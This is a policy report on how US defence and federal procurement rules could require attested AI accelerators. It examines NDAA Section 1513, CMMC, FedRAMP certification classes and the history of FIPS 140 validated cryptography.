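U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which President Trump signed into law in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data. The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS), "or take other similar action", to require contractors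 to follow the framework.

The duty applies to any company with a Pentagon contract or agreement under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI. It therefore applies to a cloud company that runs another firm's model for the Pentagon, including the data centres where it runs the model. However, the requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and task, as far as practicable. A cloud company could probably comply by securing only the machines that serve the Pentagon and leaving its other machines unchanged, which would keep captive demand small.

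The strictest requirements apply to the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest the most skilled attackers. The framework must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category for computer systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons. The section does not define "most highly capable", so the Secretary would choose the systems using risk assessments and threat reporting.

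The Pentagon is most likely to require attested accelerators in this top tier. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, have to be in the GPU's memory while the model runs. A host could keep its own staff from copying them by releasing them only to a GPU that has passed attestation and is in confidential mode. The Pentagon could reasonably make this a condition of hosting any model whose theft would harm national security.

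The Secretary must weigh this against the disadvantages of slowing AI development and deployment. Confidential mode's small slowdown when running a model is easy to defend, but the 10–13% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured in training is a real delay. The Pentagon's leadership also favours speed. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast the balancing test with Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which contains the line "speed wins". They expect that Congress may have to press the department to weigh the two sides properly.

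### Is a chip an "associated component"?

Section 1513 applies to an AI system "and all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system". The definition lists source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, development data, and software for evaluating trustworthiness, but not chips, servers or data centres.

The phrase can reasonably be read to cover processors anyway. "Including" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list, and nobody can deploy a model without a processor. The section's title refers to physical security, and its mention of counterfeit parts makes more sense for hardware than for code.

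On the other hand, courts often interpret a general phrase by the examples next to it, and every example here is a kind of information. Elsewhere, the section directs the Secretary, where feasible, to design the extra requirements generally for "all software systems" of the department. Congress also named semiconductors explicitly when it regulated them in Section 5949.

The narrower reading is somewhat stronger, but the Pentagon may not need the broader one. The framework is about how contractors protect the items on the list, which include model weights. A rule that a host may load covered weights only onto attested GPUs would be a rule about protecting weights, even though the host would have to buy particular hardware to comply.

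That argument supports attested hardware better than governed hardware. A contractor can protect weights by checking the GPU or letting the Pentagon check it. Proof of location might also qualify, since the Pentagon has an interest in knowing which building holds a sensitive model. It is much harder to see how sending a count of training operations to a civilian regulator would protect the weights, so requiring it would need a different legal basis.

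### What has come out since June

The Pentagon owed the congressional defence committees a status update by 16 June 2026, but the law does not require it to publish the update. The law also sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) noted in January. As of early December, neither a framework nor a proposed DFARS rule under Section 1513 appears to be public.

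U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets firmer dates than Section 1513. It gave the Pentagon 180 days, also until 16 June, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, among other threats, but the section doesn't require the Pentagon to change contracts. A report to Congress was due on 31 August. It must analyse commercial tools that could defend the department's AI while it runs, and identify any further legal authority the department needs. If Pentagon lawyers doubt that Section 1513 covers chips, that report would be a natural place to ask Congress for clearer wording.

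*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 20 October with contract templates for buying large language models. Vendors must supply documents showing that a model meets the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". As reported, the templates cover models and their documentation, not the hardware they run on.

How these rules were made is more interesting for hardware policy than what they require. President Trump issued an executive order in July 2025, the White House budget office followed with a memo in December, and the Pentagon had contract templates ten months later. Congress did not have to pass a new law. A president could try to require attested accelerators the same way, although a successor could drop the requirement just as quickly. For now the White House is pushing for faster purchases, and in June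 2026 it told the Pentagon, in a national security memorandum called NSPM-11, to adopt the most advanced models faster.

The fiscal 2027 defence bill does not seem to change Section 1513. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers one subcommittee's part of the bill, and its summary lists no amendment to that section. The House text also has a different Section 1513, on autonomous weapons and other AI-enabled military systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its version includes security standards for AI agents and a plan for private data centres on military bases, but nothing on attested hardware. The Pentagon would be the landlord for those data centres and perhaps also a customer, so it could put hardware conditions in the leases. Congressional leaders had not released the final text as of 4 December.

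A separate Senate bill would also impose no hardware requirements. It would have the Secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### How long a security rule takes

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC is a tiered system for checking that defence contractors protect sensitive information. It began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act, and the Pentagon finished the rules in autumn 2025.

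The first phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, relied on companies assessing themselves. The second phase would have required independent assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026. In July the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work. It also cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

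The Pentagon's request for comments drew over 1,100 responses, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said more than half favoured the pause (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). The assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. In October the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon still relies on self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

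| Requirement | Start | Milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Law of December 2019 | Final rules, autumn 2025 | Nearly 6 years |
| Semiconductor ban | Law of December 2022 | Proposed rule, February 2026 | Just over 3 years |
| Neutrality terms for language models | Executive order of July 2025 | Pentagon contract templates, October 2026 | 15 months |
| Section 1513 | Law of December 2025 | No framework apparently public by December 2026 | Nearly 1 year so far |

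Section 1513's contract rules will probably be final before autumn 2031, the date they would reach at CMMC's pace. CMMC was meant for the entire defence supply base, including many small manufacturers, while Section 1513 applies only to firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, many of which are large companies with security teams. But the new framework is supposed to extend CMMC, which will be hard while the Pentagon is redesigning CMMC.

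Even a three-year wait would be long for AI hardware. A rule that listed Blackwell's attestation features would be out of date before the first contract containing it was signed. The DFARS clause should refer to a technical standard that NIST or another body can revise, and each contract should list the approved chips and firmware.

The problems with CMMC also create an opportunity for attestation. Davies wants to move from checks that show a company's security on a single day to continuous ones. A GPU that returns a signed firmware report every 24 hours already provides a continuous check, and nobody has to visit the data centre to collect it. The report can't show whether the company vets its staff or locks its doors, so some assessors would still be necessary. In an earlier paper on AI procurement, CSET recommended reserving compliance audits for higher-risk systems because audits are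 expensive. Automatic reports would make it cheaper to check lower-risk systems too.

### Rules about where a chip comes from

Section 5949 bans chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, and lets officials add others with ties to the governments of certain countries. An accelerator needs no security features to comply, and even having every governance mechanism in the CNAS papers would not make it compliant if its server contained a banned memory chip.

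A rule about who made a chip is easier to write than one about what the chip must do. A supplier can look up the manufacturer and sign a certificate, while a rule about functions needs a definition of the feature, a test and somebody to run it. The two kinds of rule also protect against different risks. The FAR Council justifies the ban partly by the risk that an adversary could insert a backdoor or malicious firmware during production. Attestation can reveal that someone has replaced the approved firmware, but a chip with a backdoor designed into the silicon could pass every check.

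The ban would require certain suppliers to tell their customers outside government when a product contains a banned chip, though those customers could still buy it. This disclosure rule would be worth copying in a mandate for governed accelerators, which could require suppliers to tell every customer which governance mechanisms a chip has and whether they are switched on. That would give private buyers information they often lack, at little cost and without obliging them to buy anything.

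Other recent rules on AI purchases also focus on origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1532 of the act bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among others. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole government, proposed an AI clause with a similar approach on 6 March 2026 and gave the public two weeks to comment.

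According to *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, the draft would require contractors to use American AI, disclose every AI system they use on the contract, report security incidents within 72 hours and keep government data separate from other customers' data. Contractors would also be responsible for the companies whose AI they use, even if those companies have not signed the contract.

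The draft bans AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". If accelerators counted as AI components, this would exclude most of Nvidia's advanced GPUs, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. GSA almost certainly didn't intend that, and its definition of an AI system mostly covers software and data. But contractors would be right to ask for clearer wording before signing.

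Two of the draft's terms are close to functions a governed accelerator could provide. The first bars contractors from storing or sending government data outside agreed premises without written consent. The analysis mentions no technical proof of location, but a signed location check would give the government evidence that the contractor is keeping to the agreed premises. The second term lets the government run unannounced automated tests on the AI system as its users see it. The tests cover things like bias and truthfulness in the model's answers, but the contractor would have to provide an interface for them, and GSA could request a firmware report through the same interface.

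### What an agency can require without a new rule

An agency can write attestation into the technical specification for a single purchase, much as it specifies memory or power use, without waiting for a DFARS change or GSA action. But federal law generally requires officials to publish a standing clause for comment if it would apply to many contracts and impose significant costs on contractors.

The law still allows an agency to include restrictive terms in a specification only as far as necessary to meet its needs. A prospective bidder can challenge terms that go further, provided it does so before the deadline for bids. A requirement that the agency be able to check the firmware on machines that process its data is easy to defend, and the agency can point to products already on sale. A requirement that the machines report to an export-control office is harder to defend, because the report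 serves another body's purpose. An agency can therefore begin buying attested accelerators on its own authority, but it would be safer to have the backing of a statute or a government-wide regulation before requiring governed ones.

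## Can cloud certification carry the requirement into private data centres?

Cloud certification can carry the requirement into private data centres, but how far depends on whether each provider runs agencies' jobs on separate hardware. FedRAMP's rules apply to the equipment that handles agencies' data. If a provider serves agencies from a separate government region, a chip rule would cover only the chips in that region. If it runs their jobs on shared accelerators, the rule could cover hardware that mostly serves private customers. No FedRAMP rule yet requires an accelerator to attest, and in 2026 the programme moved away from prescribing particular security methods.

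### What FedRAMP certifies, and who decides

FedRAMP certifies a cloud product or service, not the company that sells it. *FedRAMP 2026*, an account of an April meeting by the consultancy Elevate Consult, gives Amazon as the standard example. FedRAMP assesses Amazon's cloud for government customers (AWS GovCloud) separately from its commercial cloud.

A certificate shows agencies that a service has completed a standard security assessment, but each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own systems. FedRAMP signs no contracts with providers and describes its enforcement powers as minimal, but it can withdraw a certification, and the provider would then lose federal business.

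The White House budget office (OMB) sets FedRAMP's scope, and GSA runs the programme. OMB's governing memo from July 2024, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, describes a FedRAMP Board that advises the head of GSA. The Board also creates and updates the security requirements in line with NIST's standards, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *FedRAMP Gets Security, Automation Overhaul in OMB Memo*. These bodies could probably add a chip requirement without a new law, provided its purpose was to protect federal data.

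A single agency has less freedom. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency may not demand information or materials beyond what FedRAMP requires unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. A daily attestation report would probably count as extra information. The preview that FedRAMP (2026) published in May also restricted additional "security requirements", with the same exception, but the final rule keeps those words only in its title. An agency can therefore argue that it may still specify attested GPUs in a contract, but it should get approval from its head or a delegate before asking a certified provider for the reports.

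Few services have been certified. FedRAMP (2025) counted just over 350 in the 13 years before fiscal 2025 and more than 100 during that year. Most certified services are software that runs on another company's certified infrastructure, so a chip rule would directly bind only the few providers that operate their own data centres. The software companies renting from them would get compliant chips without doing anything.

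### Four classes, and the Pentagon's levels

FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High impact levels, according to how much harm a breach could do. Since 2026 it has used four certification classes. It offers two types of certification. The older, Rev5, applies a long list of NIST security controls. For the newer, 20x, providers are asked for automated evidence that they are achieving certain results, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators.

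| Class | Replaces | Automated checks per indicator under 20x | Past results required | 20x applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Optional | Optional | Opened 3 August 2026 |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended | Recommended | Opened 31 August 2026 |
| C | Moderate | At least two | 6 months | Opened 31 August 2026 |
| D | High | At least four | 18 months | Pilot planned, with final packages due in March 2027 |

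FedRAMP (2026) gives the dates for the first three classes, and the certification rules it issued in June (FedRAMP, 2026) set the evidence requirements. A new service can qualify without a track record if its provider has the monitoring in place and agrees to build one up.

FedRAMP says its classes reflect how much information a provider shares and how much continuing work it commits to, and are unrelated to a service's overall security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* instead treats a class as the level of security a service provides. On FedRAMP's reading, a duty to report attestation results fits the classes more easily than a duty to buy a particular chip.

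The Pentagon adds its own requirements through four impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, for which the Pentagon largely accepts FedRAMP's Moderate assessment. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including data in national security systems, and requires stronger separation from non-government customers. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and its services run on dedicated infrastructure connected to classified networks.

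This separation limits what a chip rule could achieve outside government. The Pentagon has the strongest reasons to demand attested accelerators at Levels 5 and 6, but private customers are least likely to share the hardware at those levels. A rule at FedRAMP's Class C would cover far more commercial equipment but would be harder to justify on security grounds.

### Which accelerators are inside the boundary?

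FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in its assessment every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider decides which resources meet this test and documents them in its certification package. For Classes B to D, an independent assessor then examines the service.

Suppose a commercial region has 20,000 GPUs, and agencies never use more than 2,000 at once. If the provider's scheduling software can send an agency's job to any free GPU, all 20,000 are likely to handle federal data at some point. A rule that every GPU within the boundary must attest would then cover the whole region, although agencies use at most a tenth of it at a time.

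The provider could avoid this by labelling 2,000 GPUs as approved for federal work and configuring the scheduler to keep that work off the other 18,000. The approved GPUs wouldn't have to sit idle between agency jobs, because they could serve private customers too. A shared region therefore doesn't guarantee that the requirement will reach many more GPUs than federal work needs.

The provider would choose the less burdensome option. Blackwell GPUs can already attest, so running a daily check on all 20,000 might be easier than maintaining a separate pool. If the rule required a more expensive chip, or one that an outside body could limit, the provider would have a strong reason to buy only 2,000 of them.

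The boundary also leaves out most of the computing that worries AI regulators. When an agency uses a chatbot, its data passes through the GPUs that run the model, but the GPUs that trained the model may be in another building and never receive any federal data. A provider could reasonably exclude the training GPUs from the boundary, even if there are tens of thousands of them. FedRAMP could therefore spread attestation among the accelerators that serve AI models without reaching the largest training clusters.

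The rule could spread beyond the provider's government customers through shared hardware. A company certified under 20x can offer agencies its ordinary commercial product, so the same machines may serve agencies and other customers. FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of prioritised AI services in September 2025 (FedRAMP, 2026). If an AI company runs its certified and public products on one pool of GPUs, a rule for that pool also covers the public's conversations.

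### Separate regions and common fleets

The four largest American cloud companies that serve the government have made different choices.

Amazon's two GovCloud regions, which are isolated from its commercial regions, are certified at the old High level. Its commercial regions in the eastern and western United States have long been certified at Moderate. Agencies can rent GPUs in either kind of region through EC2, Amazon's virtual-machine service. A rule for Class D alone would mainly affect GovCloud, while a Class C rule could reach the GPUs in Amazon's commercial regions in the United States.

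Microsoft also runs a physically separate cloud, Azure Government, but its commercial Azure cloud has held High certification as well. In 2023, before Microsoft offered OpenAI's models inside Azure Government, it let government customers working there send requests over its own network to the models in commercial Azure. Those requests ran on commercial hardware.

Google mostly serves government customers from the same hardware as its other customers. Its Assured Workloads service runs a customer's work in ordinary Google Cloud regions and applies software controls, such as limits on where data is stored and which staff can support it. Google has earned High certification this way, without building a separate government region for unclassified work. For the most sensitive work, it sells a disconnected version of its cloud that runs on separate hardware.

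Oracle keeps its US government regions in separate "realms" isolated from its commercial cloud. A chip requirement for Oracle's government service would therefore have little direct effect on the large GPU clusters it rents to AI developers.

So a Class D rule would give the chipmaker a separate government order from Amazon and Oracle, and could reach part of the commercial fleet at Microsoft and Google. These arrangements show where agencies' jobs can run, but not how many accelerators those jobs can use. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires providers to publish a detailed list of certified services, but the list need not include the number or model of the chips behind them. A rule-maker would need that information to predict how much hardware a new condition would affect.

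Federal policy favours cloud infrastructure shared by government and commercial customers. Under OMB's guidance, as FedRAMP publishes it, the programme should not "incentivize or require" separate offerings for federal use. OMB hopes providers will build the security improvements they make for FedRAMP into their core products, "benefiting all customers." Supporters of governed chips want the same spillover. The 2024 memo also gave GSA a year to plan how agencies would move away from government-specific clouds.

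Some investment is going into separate infrastructure for government instead. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, in its GovCloud and classified regions. If agencies do most of their AI work there, the shared-infrastructure policy will have little effect on accelerators.

The policy also weighs against an ambitious chip rule. If private customers refused chips that report to a regulator, providers would put them in a separate government cloud, which OMB wants to avoid. Requiring a firmware check that commercial customers already buy would not create that problem.

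### From listed controls to outcomes

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, released in June, made 20x widely available after a year of pilots. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027 and stops new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP granted the first full 20x Class C certification only this autumn, so 20x has a short track record.

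Under Rev5, adding a hardware requirement would be fairly simple. NIST's catalogue of security controls already includes one, SI-7(9), for verifying the integrity of the boot process. FedRAMP's Rev5 list for Class D includes related controls on tamper resistance, signed components and code authentication, but not SI-7(9). The Board could add it and state in the guidance that it applies to accelerators. The Class C and D lists also include a control on where a service processes data, which could be the basis for a location check.

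But FedRAMP is closing Rev5 and has loosened it in the meantime. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says the programme removed most of the specific values it had set within the NIST controls and now expects providers to set their own. It also relaxed its long-standing encryption requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) says that, under the general approach, providers mostly define and justify their own security methods.

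In 20x, the closest match to attestation is an indicator called Validating Resource Integrity. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) states it in one sentence: "Use cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of machine-based information resources." A signed GPU report fits that description well, but so does checking the digital signature on a software image before loading it, which does not verify the GPU's firmware. A Class C provider needs two automated methods for the indicator, and both could be software checks.

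The main difficulty with using 20x to create demand for particular chips is who chooses the method. If FedRAMP named GPU attestation as the required method, it would depart from the programme's design, and other technology vendors would ask it to name their products too. If it left the choice to providers, many would use whatever checks they already had.

The new system is much better suited to collecting the evidence, though. Rev5 providers traditionally described their security in long documents that an assessor reviewed once a year. Providers now supply much of their information in JSON, which software can read, and 20x Class C and D providers must keep automated records of whether their security measures are working. A Class C provider that checked 2,000 GPUs every day would collect about 364,000 results in the required six months. That is too many for a person to read usefully, but a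 program could quickly find a GPU that had failed three days running or stopped reporting.

Another indicator calls for providers to generate real-time inventories from authoritative sources. An assessor could compare the inventory with the attestation results to find GPUs that had never reported. A contract's coverage clause is meant to close the same gap. AWS separates indicators that automated tools can fully validate from those that need documents or human judgement, and firmware checks would belong in the first group.

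However, this evidence usually stays with the provider. Agencies receive quarterly reports with high-level summaries, so an agency might learn that 99.8% of GPUs passed without seeing a signed report. It would then have to trust the provider's summary, even though the main advantage of signed reports is that they remove the need for that trust. FedRAMP could fix this by requiring providers to give the signed reports to an independent verifier, or at least to let assessors recheck a random sample.

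On balance, the 2026 rules make a mandate for a named chip feature less likely and a mandate for attestation results more practical. They help less with governed hardware, because an operating licence that could stop a chip would put at risk the availability of an agency's service, which FedRAMP exists partly to protect. A provider adopting such a chip might also have to classify it as a "transformative" change, which requires 30 business days' notice to FedRAMP and the provider's agency customers.

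### Two other ways to certify a data centre

The AI diffusion rule, an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, attached security conditions to the chips' destination. Companies that wanted to install large numbers of advanced chips abroad could apply for a trusted status called data-centre validated end user. They had to meet conditions on physical security, cybersecurity, staff and supply chains, and report to the department. The cybersecurity conditions drew on FedRAMP's High baseline.

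Unlike FedRAMP's requirements, those conditions did not depend on who the data centre's customers were. A facility full of controlled chips had to meet them even if it handled no US government data, so a provider couldn't shrink the boundary by moving federal work to a small pool. They also covered training clusters. The government could ask for this because the companies badly needed its permission to export the chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply, so there is no record of how well the conditions worked.

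France's SecNumCloud, run by the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, shows how demanding a certifier can be when it accepts separate infrastructure. Besides technical security, the scheme requires providers to be based in the European Union and limits non-European ownership, to protect customers' data from foreign laws. American cloud companies can't qualify directly, but S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology in its own French data centres and obtained the qualification in December 2025.

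SecNumCloud therefore changed who operates the machines for sensitive French data, but Google did not have to change its worldwide fleet. A strict chip requirement could have the same result. The EU's cybersecurity agency began drafting an EU-wide cloud certification in 2020, but member states disagreed over ownership rules like France's, and a 2024 draft dropped them. A proposal to let outside bodies monitor accelerators would probably divide governments similarly.

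### The rules for companies that own the hardware

The best opportunity to add a chip condition to FedRAMP is in rules it has not yet written. So far, FedRAMP 20x has covered services that run on infrastructure already certified under Rev5. It has no route for companies that operate their own data centres, which are the companies that buy accelerators.

FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a September 2026 proposal, would fill that gap in the Consolidated Rules for 2027. FedRAMP planned to consult large providers that run their own infrastructure, ask the public general questions in November, and publish proposed rules on 10 February 2027. FedRAMP's changelog up to 16 November doesn't list those questions, so the work may already be behind schedule.

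The same proposal would require Class D services hosted in the cloud to run on Class D infrastructure. If FedRAMP required attested accelerators at that level, an AI company selling a Class D service would have to rent from a provider that had them. But FedRAMP expects few commercial services to make the investment that Class D needs, and it plans to limit the pilot to ten participants, so a condition that applied only to Class D would start small.

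For physical infrastructure, FedRAMP wants to reuse data-centre operators' existing certifications as far as possible. If a widely used industry certification added accelerator attestation, FedRAMP could accept it, and operators might apply the check to a whole facility because their private customers rely on the same certificate. But if FedRAMP accepts today's certifications for everything below the software, it may finish the 2027 rules without asking about the accelerators.

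Anyone who wants the condition should therefore propose it during the consultation, in terms that fit 20x. The rule could require a provider to verify, at least once a day, the firmware of every accelerator on which it may schedule federal work, using a cryptographic method that an independent assessor can repeat. The provider would report how many chips passed, failed or did not respond, and what share of the region's accelerators the check covered. Providers could still limit federal work to a small pool of accelerators, but agencies and rule-makers would at least know its size.

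## Did the FIPS 140 rule spread validated cryptography beyond government?

The FIPS 140 rule spread validated cryptography well beyond government, but the algorithms themselves have spread much further. Since the 1990s, federal agencies have had to protect sensitive data with cryptographic products tested by an accredited laboratory. Makers of phones, cinema equipment and car electronics now put their products through the same tests. But software companies often sell the tested version separately or leave it switched off, and testing takes so long that newer products are on sale before the certificate arrives. Nvidia's H100 got its certificate in the summer of 2026, more than three and a half years after the chip went on sale.

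### What the laboratories test

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption, signing and key generation inside a defined boundary. Examples in FedRAMP's policy on these modules (2025) include software libraries, secure enclaves in phones and laptops, and hardware security modules, which are dedicated devices that protect keys for banks and certificate authorities. A module can also be one small block on a larger chip.

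FIPS 140 has four security levels. All four require approved algorithms, and they differ mainly in how well the module must resist physical tampering.

| Level | Main physical requirement | Protection against a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Almost none |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Useful only if somebody inspects the module later |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens it | Good against moderate skill |
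| 4 | Detection of an attack from any direction, and a response to abnormal voltage or temperature | The strongest the standard offers |

A module's overall level is its lowest level in any area. Apple, for example, lists its Secure Key Store at Level 2 overall with Level 3 physical security. An agency that operates its own accelerators might accept Level 2, but a regulator that distrusts the operator would want Level 3 or 4, because tamper-evident seals don't help the regulator if it never inspects the hardware in person.

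To get a certificate, a vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. NIST runs the programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's reviewers send questions to the laboratory and the vendor, and issue a certificate once they are satisfied.

Agencies have little legal room to refuse to follow the FIPS 140 rule. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, and the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 removed agency heads' power to waive federal information-processing standards. The planned ban on Chinese semiconductors, by contrast, allows waivers.

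The first version, FIPS 140-1, came out in 1994, and the validation programme opened the following year. FIPS 140-2 followed in 2001 and FIPS 140-3 in 2019. FIPS 140-3 adopts an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which other countries can use for their own schemes. NIST began validating modules against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020.

On 21 September 2026, NIST moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), agencies can keep a historical module in an existing system if they accept the risk, but they should not buy one for a new system. NIST had also moved many certificates to the list in July 2022, when it tightened its rules on how two parties agree on a key (FedRAMP, *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status*, 2022). A vendor can therefore lose an active certificate without changing its product.

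### Who seeks a certificate without having to

NIST's web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, last revised November 2026) reports over 5,000 modules validated since the programme began and over 1,000 still active. The active count probably predates the September cut-off. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found only 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December.

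NIST has been issuing certificates unusually fast. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the testing company atsec, dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026, and Hurst's post includes number 5601. NIST therefore issued about 156 certificates in just over four months, compared with an average of about 180 a year since 1995.

This growth is weak evidence of spillover. Many vendors needed a new certificate only because their FIPS 140-2 certificate was about to lapse. One supplier can also need several certificates. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, had seven entries in the review queue at the end of November.

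The queue of applicants that NIST (2026) published on 30 November includes Alibaba's cloud business and Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker. In 2018, Congress barred agencies from buying Hikvision's surveillance equipment. A separate NIST (2026) list of modules in laboratory testing includes products from Hyundai's software arm and two Beijing companies that make key-storage devices. These firms must expect someone other than a US agency to value the certificate. The lists don't identify those customers, and some of them may be other governments or American contractors.

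Private rules explain part of the demand. Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for digital certificates, has required software publishers to keep their code-signing keys in certified hardware. The hardware can qualify through FIPS 140 Level 2 or Common Criteria, an international security certification. The Hollywood studios' specification for digital cinema calls for FIPS 140 Level 3 in the equipment that decrypts films. Barco, a Belgian projector maker, had a cinema module in the final stage of NIST's review in November.

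These bodies could use a finished standard and an existing network of laboratories instead of creating their own. A standard for governed accelerators could spread the same way if a private body had its own reason to cite it. An AI developer worried about theft of its model weights might require Level 3 protection for the keys on any GPU it rents, but that worry would give it no reason to require metering.

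Federal rules also apply directly to some private companies. Defence contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must encrypt it with validated modules. Health regulators offer an incentive instead. A hospital that loses encrypted patient data does not have to notify the patients if its encryption follows federal guidance, which cites FIPS 140.

### Good algorithms spread further than certificates

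NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and it now protects most web traffic, phones and stored data. Much of the software that uses AES has no FIPS 140 certificate. Companies had plenty of reasons to adopt AES without a purchasing rule, since it was free and fast and had won an open international competition.

NIST's economic studies mostly measure the value of the encryption algorithms. Leech, Ferris and Scott estimated for NIST in 2018 that AES had produced at least $250 billion in economic benefits over 20 years. A 2001 study estimated that AES's predecessor, the Data Encryption Standard, had saved between $345 million and $1.2 billion, mainly in banking. Neither estimate isolates what the purchasing rule or the laboratory tests added, so a supporter of governed chips can't cite the $250 billion as the return on a mandate.

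There is better evidence that testing improves the products tested. According to an early NIST survey, laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules they tested. Vendors had to fix those flaws to get a certificate, and any private customer who bought the same module benefited too.

But the rule can also slow the adoption of good algorithms. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and browsers already use it. OpenSSL, a free library used in much internet software, added two of the new algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in April 2025. Its validated version received a certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Of the 854 records that Hurst examined, 23 (less than 3%) covered either algorithm. In this case, private users adopted post-quantum cryptography first, while buyers who needed validated products waited.

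### A mode that most buyers never need

Many products serve both groups of customers by offering FIPS mode, a setting that restricts the product to its validated module and approved algorithms. Google's programming language Go has included its module in every copy since version 1.24, but FIPS mode is off by default. Windows has a similar setting, but in 2014 Microsoft stopped recommending it to customers without a regulatory need for it, partly because it could break applications.

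Other vendors ship separate versions. Canonical distributes Ubuntu's validated modules through its Ubuntu Pro subscription, apart from the standard release. Amazon's cloud offers separate FIPS web addresses for many of its services. Nvidia labels some of its software "Government ready", which its *Appendix C* defines as meeting customers' requirements up to FedRAMP High.

Apple instead ships the same cryptographic module to every customer. Even iPhone owners who have never heard of FIPS 140 are therefore already using the version that Apple submits for testing. Apple controls the chip, the operating system and the main applications, so it has fewer compatibility problems than Microsoft.

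Go has validated cryptography built in, and the iPhone also has it switched on. Neither product has to send an outside verifier evidence that it is using the validated module, so FIPS 140 offers no precedent for the third degree, reporting.

Software vendors don't generally publish how many customers use FIPS mode. Probably few people turn it on unless they need it, since it is optional and can break applications. Even customers who need it can have trouble getting it. Hurst points out that a manufacturer may have built a copy of OpenSSL into its program. Updating the library on the host machine doesn't change that copy, so the customer has to ask the manufacturer for a new build.

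### Time and money

Validation can take longer than the life of a product. By 17 September 2024, a laboratory had the security engine from one of Amazon's Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage in its servers, according to the *FIPS 140 IUT entry* from sec-certs, an academic project that tracks security certificates. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the module then spent 377 days on NIST's list of modules in process, including 329 waiting for a reviewer and only 25 in the first review. It reached the final stage on 5 June 2026, more than 20 months after testing began. An Intel network chip spent 341 days on the same list, including 250 waiting for review, sec-certs found.

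The queue has since shrunk. It held 281 modules in February 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 181 at the end of November. Another 226 were in laboratories. Some of the February backlog came from vendors trying to replace their FIPS 140-2 certificates before September, so NIST may not face that pressure again until the next version of the standard.

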